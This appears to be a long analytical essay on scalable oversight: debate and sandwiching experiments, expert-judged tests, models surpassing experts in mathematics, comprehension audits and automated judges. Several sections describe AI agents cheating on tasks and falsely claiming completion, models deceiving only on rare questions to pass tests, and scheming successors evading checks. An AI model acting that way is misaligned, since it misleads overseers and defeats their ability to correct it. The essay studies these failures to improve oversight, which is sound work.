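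These scores apply only to the 620 cases Jiang and colleagues kept, in which the two advisers initially disagreed and exactly one was right. Choosing between the advisers by tossing a coin would score 50% on these cases, about what debate achieved. Always trusting the better adviser would score 64.6%, slightly more than disagreement resolution. Disagreement resolution beat the better adviser with one pair of models, by 67.6% to 64.9%, but fell well short with the other, at 56.5% compared with 64.4%.

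The filter is a sensible way to concentrate on cases where a protocol can make a difference, but it enlarges that difference. Suppose two advisers answer 1,000 questions. They are both right on 600, both wrong on 150, and split on the remaining 250 with one of them right. If the judge accepts any answer on which they agree, the published rates imply these totals:

| Method | Right on the 250 split questions | Right on all 1,000 |
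|---|---|---|
| Debate | 49.2% | 72.3% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% | 75.5% |
| Always trusting the better adviser | 64.6% | 76.2% |

The gain over debate shrinks from 12.9 points to 3.2. The filter also removes the 150 questions on which both advisers are wrong, so results on the filtered set can't show how a protocol performs on them. These are the most dangerous cases for an overseer, because the advisers agree and the judge has no warning.

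The filtered set also leaves unclear how much oversight the judges provided. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, almost always accepted their joint answer. It did so in 363 of 365 such cases with one pair of advisers and in all 242 with the other. The advisers sometimes agreed on the wrong answer, and GPT-4o switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 36% of its recorded moves.

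Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers follow their instructions and reason in good faith, and say that a dishonest adviser would threaten debate and disagreement resolution about equally. That seems too favourable to disagreement resolution, because a persuasive liar can win over the other adviser, and the judge then sees agreement. In debate, an honest opponent keeps arguing against the lie to the end. Disagreement resolution may still be useful to an overseer who can trust the advisers, especially with a very weak judge. With stronger judges, debate did better by about three points.

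### What holds across tasks

An opponent helps most often when it gives the judge something specific to check that a lone adviser would have left out. In the hidden-story experiments this was a passage from the story, and in the 2026 code and puzzle experiments it was a flaw in a visible solution. The benefit disappeared when judges already had both sides' quotations or did not check what the critic told them. This pattern holds across reading, programming and logic, although the evidence for programming and logic comes from three successful pairs of models.

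Long exchanges have less support. One-turn debates worked as well as two-turn debates in Arnesen's experiment, and a single critique worked as well as a full debate in Elasky's. Human judges may need more rounds than models do, but nobody in these studies compared short and long debates with human judges while keeping everything else the same.

Whether debate beats an adviser who is usually right still depends on the task and the models. The large gains with human judges come mainly from experiments that hide a story from the judges, where the main obstacle is a lack of information. In the Carro experiment, which hid no text, human judges improved, but their final accuracy was not clearly better than guessing. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) call debate promising for contested questions, on which judges often already hold firm opinions.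 The judges in the Michael experiment had no such opinions, because they had never heard of the characters they were asked about.

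## What does success on a test task show about alignment?

Suppose a careful experiment finds that debate raises non-experts' accuracy on biology questions from 75% to 85%. A developer who wants to supervise a new model with debate could draw four conclusions from that result, each stronger than the last.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How far the experiments described so far have got |
|---|---|---|
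| The protocol raises accuracy on these questions | A fair baseline and fresh questions | Reached, for debates about a hidden story |
| It raises accuracy on other questions that experts can check | The same protocol, unchanged, on new subjects and new kinds of task | Partly reached: Kenton and colleagues found gains with hidden texts and mixed results elsewhere |
| It works when the model is trying to mislead | A skilled deceiver who gains from fooling the supervisor and chooses when to do it | Partly reached, with debaters and consultants assigned to a wrong answer |
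| It works where no expert can check | An argument for why results on checkable questions should carry over, since nobody can mark the answers | Not reached |

Evidence for a narrow claim gives little support to a broader one. If Kenton and colleagues had tested only tasks in which a text was hidden from the judge, they could easily have concluded that debate helps weak judges in general.

Bowman and colleagues thought debate was well suited to testing oversight of misleading models. Even a usually helpful model is under pressure to make the best case for a wrong answer when it has to defend one, which is an advantage over ordinary chat. But a debate judge knows that one side is wrong, and the experimenters decide which. A model with its own aim could tell the truth almost all the time and mislead only where it mattered. If it misled on one question in 1,000, a test of 300 questions would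 have a 74% chance of including none of those questions.

### What the 2022 definition measures

The conclusion also depends on the test's definition of misalignment. In the 2022 experiment, a model counted as misaligned if it could do a task after modest help, such as a few worked examples, but did it badly when asked without that help.

Modest changes to the prompt made the model much more accurate. On MMLU, adding five solved questions raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 61.9%, and the best prompting method, which also added step-by-step reasoning, raised it to 65.6%. Participants using the model reached 75.4%. Better prompting, which needed no human supervisor, therefore accounted for 8.4 of the 18.2 points between the plain prompt and the assisted participants, or 46%. On QuALITY, it accounted for 44%.

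The part of the gap that closes when a model reasons step by step does not seem to be misalignment. A student who gets a sum wrong in their head but right on paper was not withholding the answer. Reasoning step by step gives a model more computation to work with, so some of the improvement is extra ability. The rest is better elicitation, which means drawing out more of what the model can already do. Developers now train models to reason before they answer, which removes much of this gap without making the models more honest.

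Bowman and colleagues conceded that their prompting results were weak evidence of misalignment. They relied more on the finding that people working with the model did much better than the model alone, which they took as an initial sign of some misalignment. But this improvement is evidence that the model was withholding knowledge only if the participants didn't supply the extra correct answers themselves.

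The definition does have practical advantages. Researchers can apply it using scores alone, without guessing at a model's motives, which make no difference to a patient who gets bad advice. But it can misclassify models in both directions.

A hypothetical hospital asks a model to turn nurses' notes into a medication record. On this ward, "R" beside a drug means that the patient refused it, but in every note the model has seen before, it means "received". The model gets 50% of the entries right when staff only ask for the record, and 95% right when they include five worked examples. By the 2022 definition, the model is capable of the task and misaligned on it, even though it lacked only the ward's meaning of "R". A protocol that prompted non-experts to explain such codes would score very well, but its success would be no evidence about whether they could supervise a deceptive model.

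A model could give accurate medical advice except when one company's blood-pressure drug is slightly worse than a rival's. In those cases, which make up 1% of patients' questions, it would recommend the company's drug anyway. It would score 99% when simply asked, which better prompting could hardly improve, so it would pass as aligned. A random test of 100 questions has a 37% chance of including none of these cases. If the test includes one, the model loses a single point, which looks like an ordinary mistake. To find the pattern, an expert would have to suspect that the model favors the company and write questions where that would change its answer.

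### Approval and quality

When Cotra published her proposal, the alignment researcher John Wentworth raised the related worry that training on human approval produces work that looks good to people, whether or not it is good. He expected any project that judged its success entirely by human feedback to be useless at best. He also expected such projects to produce the most impressive demonstrations, because investors and engineers are human judges too.

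Wentworth considered sandwiching the most promising part of the proposal because it addresses this problem directly. The experts take no part in training, so the model has not learned what pleases them. Still, he thought there was an 80% chance that nobody could solve sandwiching across different domains without a major conceptual advance.

Wentworth based this pessimism on ordinary business. A business owner knows what they want from a contract but not the law, while a lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. They face the same problem as a non-expert and a model. Although people have had centuries of practice at closing this gap, Wentworth expected an owner who was also an expert in contracts to end up with a much better contract. He had seen the same problem with product designers who could not code and with home buyers who relied on a well-meaning mortgage salesman.

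Cotra agreed that the experts and their data must stay out of training, and said she should have stressed this more. But she thought attempts at sandwiching could themselves lead to the conceptual advance. She said so little work had gone into the problem that nobody knew whether it was fairly easy or very hard.

The comparison with lawyers is good evidence about ordinary consultation but weaker evidence about oversight protocols. Unlike a client with a lawyer, a supervisor can ask a model the same question 50 times, wiping its memory in between, or have an exact copy of the model look for faults in its draft. Another participant in the discussion suggested giving the supervisor much more time to think, since an owner who studied the relevant law for a year might match the expert. That is too expensive with people, but many copies of a model, each working briefly on part of the question,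 might do something similar.

Later work supports Wentworth's central worry. Wen and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a similar problem with AI agents whose work other AIs review. Agents that cheated and overstated their results achieved less but looked better, so the reviewers' ratings could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress. Some write-ups fooled reviewers that had been told to look for that kind of cheating. However, the reviewers were easily fooled models, and a human specialist with enough time might have caught more.

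Sandwiching reduces the problem because experts are harder to fool, but it doesn't remove it, because the experts' verdict is still a form of human approval. How much this matters depends on how easily the experts can check the work. One commenter pointed out that a bad answer to "what is a room-temperature superconductor?" is unlikely to fool anyone for long, because a laboratory can test the material. An expert judging a business strategy has no such test.

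### Medical advice and moral advice

Another commenter thought that moral advice would require conceptual progress that medical advice would not. Cotra disagreed, saying that any dividing line would be how hard it is for evaluators to tell what is going on, not whether the question is moral. She suggested sandwiching for both kinds of advice, though she was not sure it would work.

The commenter answered that a model succeeds at medical advice if it tells people what experts already know. But experts disagree on moral questions, and none of them need be mistaken. The commenter imagined crowd workers who mostly oppose abortion and experts who mostly support a right to it. The workers would have little reason to accept a method that turned their judgments into the experts' judgments. The experts might object just as strongly if the same method took their own views a step further.

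Cotra's dividing line fits moral questions that are hard because they are complicated, but it does not address disagreement that would remain if everyone understood the question perfectly. Suppose non-experts agree with a panel on 30% of moral questions before using a protocol and on 70% afterwards. The same rise on factual questions would be a large improvement, but on moral questions it might only mean that the model had talked people out of their own views. The gap recovered would be the same in both cases.

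Wentworth thought this objection mattered less for safety than it seemed. In his view, most human values are too obvious for people to think of them as moral questions. Someone who asks for a fusion power plant wants one that nobody can easily turn into a bomb, whether or not they say so. Experts can agree on such requirements, so sandwiching can test whether non-experts get a model to respect them.

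### A model that expects the check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of highly capable AI, saw some promise in Cotra's sandwiching proposal. Researchers could try to build a system that does not fool people who are easily fooled, then have people who are harder to fool check whether they had succeeded. He thought the check was sound only if researchers did not repeat it too often and the system was not capable enough to anticipate it.

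He also wanted researchers to state the conditions that held during an experiment and might not hold later. He gave three examples:

- The model could not yet understand human psychology in detail.
- Training had put only a little pressure on the model to find answers that people would accept.
- The situations in the test resembled those in which people would use the model, which may stop being true once a highly capable system starts changing the world around it.

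None of the experiments on debate or chat varied these conditions systematically, so a success could depend on any of them.

Yudkowsky's larger concern was that nobody could see what GPT-3 was thinking. The model clearly contained a lot of medical knowledge, but researchers did not know where it was stored or how to make the model use it. He preferred work on that problem to training the model from the outside with better feedback. Evan Hubinger, then also at MIRI, agreed that tools for reading a model's reasoning were valuable, but thought researchers had already lost if a model was actively trying to trick them. He wanted to use the tools during training to avoid producing such a model. Cotra was wary of training models to look good on these tools, because that could make the tools less reliable.

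Cotra accepted that her projects were not designed to expose a model that behaves well until it no longer has to, but said no equally practical line of research addressed this problem directly. She expected weaker models to show small-scale deception first, which researchers could study while the stakes were low. She also attributed a significant share of the risk to more ordinary failures. She later wrote about how simple forms of training could lead to an AI takeover, but in a discussion after that she was still fairly optimistic about using sandwiching to test careful versions of debate and similar methods.

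Her expectation has proved partly right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29%. Researchers now have plenty of bad behaviour to study. But these are the cases that developers caught, often because the models' written reasoning revealed their intentions. A protocol that catches such models may still miss one that hides its intentions.

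### Just beyond the best experts

Cotra argued from continuity that test results can be applied where no expert can check. If tools built without using the experts' knowledge let people at several levels of ability match expert judgments in several fields, she saw no particular reason for the tools to stop working when models went from slightly less capable than the best people to slightly more capable.

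The argument is reasonable, since there may be nothing special about the exact level of the best human expert. But the easiest way to test it is to have laypeople, students and junior professionals supervise the same model, which varies the gap between supervisor and model while keeping the model's capability fixed. Models beyond the level of the best experts would be more capable than the one tested. A protocol might cope with a wide gap when the model is mediocre and fail with a narrow gap when the model is very good at predicting what will persuade people.

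A better test would raise the ability of the supervisors and the model together. Laypeople could supervise a weak model, students a stronger one and junior professionals a stronger one still, with a similar gap in each pair. If the protocol recovered about 80% of the distance to expert performance every time, that would support Cotra's argument. If the figures were 80%, 70% and 60%, the protocol would be getting less effective as models improved, and would probably do worse still at the next step. Even a flat trend could not rule out a sudden change, such as a model becoming able to recognise when it is being tested.

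Continuity also supports extrapolating only to slightly more capable models. If a protocol has a 95% chance of surviving each increase in capability, and the chances are independent, it has only a 60% chance of surviving ten increases. While models remain less capable than the best experts, the experts' verdicts would reveal a failure and the researchers could repair the protocol, but once models surpass those experts, supervisors would continue to get convincing answers and might not notice that the protocol had failed.

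### Safety research as the task

Developers may soon need to oversee work in which this problem is unusually severe. In May 2026, Geoffrey Irving and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examined plans to have AI agents do much of the research on aligning their successors. Under such a plan, one generation of agents helps people estimate the probability that the next is not scheming, that is, not pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which help assess the generation after them.

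*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that the plan could go badly wrong even if the research agents are not scheming, because much of the work consists of fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is unreliable. The paper presents no new experiments. For example, researchers cannot safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests. They then have to decide what the results imply about the model's behaviour elsewhere, and experts may disagree about that.

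Someone must also combine the findings, which is hard because their errors may be correlated. The paper gives a hypothetical example of ten studies that each suggest a new model is safe but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose the model has a 50% chance of scheming before anyone sees the studies. Each study is certain to be reassuring if the model is safe, and has a 50% chance of being reassuring if it is scheming. If the studies are independent, ten reassuring results lower the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case all ten studies will be reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. Ten reassuring results then lower the probability of scheming only to about 9%.

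An expert who checked the studies one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them. An oversight test that scores each answer separately would miss the same problem, because a protocol could help non-experts judge every study correctly and still leave them far too confident overall. To test for this, researchers would have to give participants bundles of related evidence and score the conclusions they draw. A bundle of ten studies takes much longer to judge than a single answer but counts as only one item.

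Irving and his colleagues expect AI agents' research mistakes to be harder to catch than people's. Training agents on reviewers' approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might reveal a test's purpose to the model taking it by naming a file "scheming_test.py". Copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots, and they can produce more work than anyone has time to review.

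Human scientists have made large shared errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and physicists abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. The delay in correcting that error did little harm, but a developer that wrongly concludes a powerful model is safe may find out only after deploying it.

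The paper still recommends expert-judged tests, using tasks that an expert can supervise and a non-expert cannot. It also suggests taking answers from research projects that finished after a model's training data ends. A model and a non-expert could try to work out what a project would find, and researchers could compare their conclusion with the actual result. Experts would not have to agree on the right answer, but this approach favours projects that reached a clear result, which are probably not the ones on which judgment is hardest. Irving and his colleagues also acknowledge that, for now, researchers can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than people.

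### A test with an open-ended document

In a study published in February 2026, Zhou and colleagues tried to apply expert evaluation to a less structured task than a multiple-choice exam, specifying a website. A user starts with a short request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". The system divides the job into a tree of smaller decisions and works through the branches in turn. At each one, the user mostly chooses between options or ranks them, but can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". The system records these preferences and revises the rest of the tree to fit them. When no decisions remain, a model writes the full specification.

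The table gives the average share of the target document's requirements that the specifications met, across 37 websites.

| Model writing the specification | No questions asked | Free-form chat | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The headline gain of 54% is for Gemini and compares structured questions with free-form chat, which did worse than asking no questions. Compared with asking no questions, the gain from structured questions was 19% for Gemini, 39% for GPT-5 and less than 4% for Claude.

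These results suggest that structured questions can help people specify what they want, at least with some models. They provide much less evidence about alignment in the sense of trustworthiness. The model's main handicap was not knowing what the user wanted, so it resembles the model that misread the nurses' notes. The simulated user could consult the target document and recognise the right option when it appeared. The scoring rule also did not penalise unwanted features, so a specification that included everything would have scored perfectly.

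The expert also had a small role, since a language model did the grading in the main experiments. Only one hired non-expert tried the system, on ten cases, though that person's scores rose as they answered more questions. A fuller test would need many such users, and specialists to grade the documents without knowing which method produced them.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a smaller model to ask better questions, at first rewarding it only for fewer "don't care" answers. The specifications improved slightly overall, from 0.527 to 0.536, but on the three parts of the document that training had not covered, the average fell from 0.500 to 0.487. When the reward also depended on how well the specification matched the target document, the average for those parts rose to 0.518. The differences are small and may be chance, and the fall did not occur when GPT-5 wrote the specifications. Still,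 we would expect this pattern from Wentworth's argument, because a user can find every question relevant and still end up with a worse document.

The paper also warns that an early misunderstanding can shape all the later questions, so that the system settles on the wrong goal and sticks to it. In the experiment, comparing the specification with the target document would reveal this. With a real user, a software expert could find the specification professional without knowing that it describes the wrong website.

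## What happens when models overtake the experts?

The expert who approves the wrong website lacks information about one user. An expert can also fall behind the model in the expert's own subject, and then the test loses its standard. Suppose an expert and a model answer the same yes-or-no questions. The expert is right with probability *e*, the model is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the expert is

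$$\frac{e(1-a)}{e(1-a) + a(1-e)}$$

The table applies this to an expert who is right 90% of the time.

| Model's accuracy | Disagreements in which the expert is right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 79% |
| 80% | 69% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 97% | 22% |

When the weakest model disagrees with an expert, the disagreement is good evidence that the model made a mistake, but with the strongest model, the mistake is more likely to be the expert's. The crossover comes when the model and the expert are equally accurate, because each is then right in half of their disagreements. This is true however many mistakes they have in common.

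Tests that use stored answer keys fail in a different way. A correct key stays correct however good the models become, but as they improve, they make fewer and fewer errors for an oversight protocol to catch.

### How long two tests lasted

When Rein and colleagues released GPQA in November 2023, their best result with GPT-4 was 39%. That put the model between the non-experts (34%) and the experts (65%), as sandwiching requires. Ten months later, in September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* reported about 78% for its model o1 on the Diamond questions. OpenAI had recruited people with PhDs to answer the same questions, and they scored 69.7%.

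In February 2026, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3% on Diamond, which means it missed about 11 of the 198 questions. The specialists who checked Diamond for *FindTheFlaws* disputed seven of its official answers, so errors in the answer key could explain many of those misses.

Rein estimated two hours of paid work per question, or about 900 hours for all 448. A panel of 20 people who each gave five hours a month would need nine months to do that much work, almost as long as the model stayed below the experts. A larger panel could work faster but would take longer to recruit and vet.

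FrontierMath's hardest problems, Tier 4, lasted slightly longer. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. Epoch released a corrected version with 43 problems in June 2026. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that version less than three months later, in September, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are hard to compare exactly because the problems changed, but that change can't account for a rise of this size.

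Researchers can still use saturated questions in some experiments. They can give participants an older model that makes more mistakes, or assign a debater to argue for the wrong answer, however much it knows. The results then describe supervision of a weaker model, or of a strong model that has been told to lie.

OpenAI expanded its testing of models on open problems after its existing mathematics benchmarks stopped being useful, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. An open problem has no answer key, so someone has to check the proof.

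### Finding an answer and checking one

A mathematician who could not have found a proof may still be able to follow it and spot a false step. Experts can therefore remain useful judges after models become better than them at answering questions. In July 2025, three former International Mathematical Olympiad medallists graded an OpenAI model's written proofs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that nobody could hire enough people to grade such proofs for training.

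Checking became more specialised as the problems got harder. In February 2026, OpenAI tried all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge for which researchers set problems from their own fields. At least two of the problems had been open for years before the researchers solved them. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), such attempts are hard to verify without expert review.

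This advantage depends on an answer being easier to check than to find. A reader can check a proof step by step, whereas a business plan may contain no false sentence and still fail. In EuroExec, though, the experts were also well ahead of every model at giving business advice themselves.

Limited evidence suggests that experts also remain ahead in open-ended AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a tabular model has drifted from the data the model was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power. They could search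 the web, but the papers' findings weren't online.

The authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had started with hypotheses much like the authors' own. But they abandoned promising ideas after small tests. One planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of using the model's internal signals to detect drift, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal would help, which its reviewer called a "huge leap".

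AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections while the agents were still working. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. The objections therefore don't establish that AI can already judge research it can't produce.

The authors knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways, so the result does not depend on one model. But Kirgis and colleagues could study only two research questions, because grading took days and needed graders with deep knowledge of each one. Ordinary peer review is easier to get but much less reliable. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on whether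 to accept about a quarter of them.

### More proofs than anyone can read

Even experts who can check any single result may not be able to check them all. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a collection of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts belong to 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of the model on about 4,000 problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computation in ChatGPT Pro. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

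That leaves roughly 216 main results for people to check, if each family has one. If each takes a referee 20 hours, checking them all would take about 4,300 hours and occupy the panel of 20 specialists for three and a half years. Mathematics has far more than 20 possible referees, but each result needs one from its own area. The model needed about 650 hours of computation for the same results, and it can work on many at once.

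The release was a sharp change from August, when OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included a Lean proof of each result.

A day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports the company's statement that its own audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding them. The 17 affected manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but this is weak evidence of the error rate, since hardly anyone could have read the rest in a day.

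Independent checking has been slow and patchy. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven of interest, only one of which had a Lean proof. In late November, more than half of the proofs still had no formal check. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell how often the model succeeds.

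Some manuscripts are hard to check because they are badly written. In an essay that Superinteressante republished as *“Matematicalipse”?*, a mathematician at Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so incomprehensible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. The Monash mathematician also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and it labelled at least one prominent result a serious hallucination. Two models from the same company have now given conflicting answers about that result, and a mathematician still has to read the proof to find out which is right.

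### What a formal proof leaves open

Lean removes much of the referee's work. If the code runs without errors, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, and nobody has to trust the model or follow its reasoning. Formalising can also be quick. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid motion, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify the solution.

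But someone must still check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes did not match the accompanying paper, according to *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times. Hansen thought the Lean proof probably did solve the problem, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. If so, a referee who approved the paper because the code ran would have approved an argument that no computer had checked.

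A larger dispute followed on 26 October, when OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. A committee of five physicists withheld the 1,147-page manuscript while it checked the result, and later released it. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), Peter Woit of Columbia University argues that the model proved only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem specifically excludes. Woit is openly hostile to the announcement, but his objection concerns the theorem's statement, so the Lean code could be flawless even if he is right. He adds in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026) that the outside assessments mainly checked whether the code matched the claims in ordinary language.

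Formal proof also can't show that a result is new or worth having. Outside mathematics, it can check some software, where people can state precisely what a program must do. It can't check medical advice, a website for a user with vague wishes, or a judgment about whether an experiment shows that a model is safe.

### Auditing the people instead

AI developers face the same problem of volume in their own research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues that the amount of AI-written work could overwhelm human oversight long before any of it becomes too difficult for experts. It finds that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code has grown while human review comments per line have fallen.

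It proposes testing whether the people responsible for research understand it. Independent auditors choose a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained. The contribution may consist of hundreds of agent runs, but whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to answer for all of it without AI assistance. The auditors question them much as examiners question a doctoral candidate.

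The contributors need a thorough understanding of the design, how the implementation behaves and the process that produced it. They also need good familiarity with the findings and the analysis. They aren't expected to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field knows. Together they must cover every important aspect, though no single person has to. If they fail, they stop developing the contribution and hold back any release that depends on it until they fix the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release and must roll back affected releases.

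Auditors check only a sample of contributions, so a few audits can detect a widespread problem but will probably miss a rare one. If a team doesn't understand 20% of its contributions, ten random audits have an 89% chance of including at least one of those. If one contribution out of 500 hides a dangerous flaw, ten audits have a 2% chance of selecting it. The audits also test whether people understand the work, which doesn't guarantee that the work is right. Nineteenth-century physicists could have explained the aether very well, although it doesn't exist. Auditors also need enough expertise to recognise a bluff, so the proposal adds to the demand for scarce specialists.

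### Finding another standard

Researchers can move their tests to subjects where experts are still ahead, as mathematicians did when they wrote Tier 4. This delays the problem, but each move probably leaves fewer people qualified to write and judge the questions. It also doesn't help with work in the subjects left behind. A protocol that succeeds on business advice may not help anyone supervise a model that is better at mathematics than every mathematician.

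Combining specialists can make the reference judgment more accurate than the model again for a while. When a model that is right 95% of the time disagrees with an expert who is right 90% of the time, the expert is right only 32% of the time. The majority verdict of three such experts, if their errors are independent, is right 97% of the time overall and in 65% of its disagreements with the same model. Once the model reaches 99% accuracy, the panel is right in only 26% of their disagreements. Specialists from different fields can also divide up a question too broad for any one of them, but each may approve their own part while nobody is competent to judge the whole.

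For some tasks, researchers can score a model without experts by waiting for the outcome, as with a forecast of share prices. But a year's wait is longer than the ten months models took to overtake experts on GPQA, so the model that made the forecast may be obsolete by the time anyone can score it. Researchers can never see some outcomes, such as what would have happened to a patient on the other treatment. Other outcomes, such as a model turning on its users, they would see too late for the result to be useful.

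Cotra made three suggestions for this stage in her 2021 proposal, though she stressed that she was very unsure what it would look like. Her example was a model that picks shares better than any professional. Researchers could train one version on feedback from top hedge fund analysts and another on feedback from ordinary people. Both groups would have the best available tools and AI assistance. If the assistance works as intended, the raters' expertise should hardly matter, and the two versions should behave alike.

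If analysts and laypeople behaved differently, that would show that at least one group had failed to get the best out of the model. Similar behaviour is harder to interpret, because a blind spot in the AI assistant may lead both groups to approve the same bad picks. The comparison therefore can't detect errors that come from the tools they share.

To check her first suggestion, Cotra proposed that researchers compare the version trained on the assisted analysts' feedback with one trained on how the shares performed over a year. She wanted this only as a research check, and found the idea of having to train highly capable models entirely on such outcomes frightening. The comparison has the same limits as any other test that requires waiting for results.

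Her most speculative idea was to look inside the model. Researchers would first build tools that let professional Go players learn something new about the game by examining AlphaGoZero. If the tools worked, analysts could use them to check whether the share-picking model was really trying to choose the best shares. Go is a good place to start because players can test what they learn by seeing whether they win more games. A tool that passes this test might still mislead people about a model that gives moral or political advice, and no final score would expose the mistake.

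## Can cheaper judges replace the experts?

Where experts still outperform the models, a cheaper judge might save some of their time. A language model can grade an answer in seconds for a few cents. However, an automated judge cannot decide the result of an oversight test on its own. If a model could reliably tell when a non-expert participant had accepted a bad answer, the participant could have asked that model. The judge needs knowledge that the participants lacked, and that knowledge has to come from experts.

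### Rubrics that experts write and models apply

An expert's verdict applies to only one output, but a model can use a rubric to check every later answer to the same question, including answers from protocols that don't exist yet.

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) has 5,000 health conversations, and 262 doctors wrote separate criteria for each one. A criterion might require the answer to name a particular medicine and its dose. The automated judge only has to mark each criterion as met or unmet. According to *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), HealthBench's developers reported that GPT-4.1 matched the doctors on all 34 criteria they evaluated.

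PaperBench, also from OpenAI in 2025, applies the idea to research. AI agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, and rubrics developed with the papers' authors divide the work into 8,316 requirements. The best automated judge reached an F1 score of 0.83 against human grades. That score is hard to interpret without knowing how closely a second expert's grades would have matched the first's.

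OpenAI's GDPval (2025) compares an automated judge with experts, although the judge chooses between whole pieces of work instead of using a rubric. Experts in 44 occupations made the same kind of choice without knowing which work came from a model. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and the automated judge agreed with an expert 66% of the time.

The five-point difference is small, but agreement rates can hide systematic bias. When ten experts share the grading, one may be strict and another may prefer long answers, and these biases partly cancel out. A single automated judge applies the same biases to every item. If it scores long answers higher and a new protocol produces longer ones, the protocol will seem better than it is.

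### Clinicians and models in Rwanda

Williams and colleagues tested automated judges on a harder kind of rubric. Community health workers in Rwanda wrote requests for clinical advice, and local clinicians and five language models answered them. Six doctors from Butaro District Hospital graded about 3,000 answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus, likelihood of harm and understanding of local conditions. Two doctors graded each answer separately, then discussed any scores that differed by more than one point.

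These grades came from an earlier benchmark, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, which paid the doctors about $9.17 for each answer they graded. The most expensive automated judge cost about 12 cents per answer, or 75 times less. Grading all 3,000 answers once would therefore cost about $27,500 with doctors and $366 with that judge.

A judge matched the doctors on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. The table's last column shows the factor by which the odds of a higher score rose with each standard deviation of extra length. A value of 1 would mean length made no difference.

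| Judge | Criteria matched, out of 11 | Main tendency | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 4 | Mixed | 2.57 |
| MedGemma | 3 | Mixed | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Too harsh on 8 criteria | 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Too lenient on 8 criteria | 3.38 |
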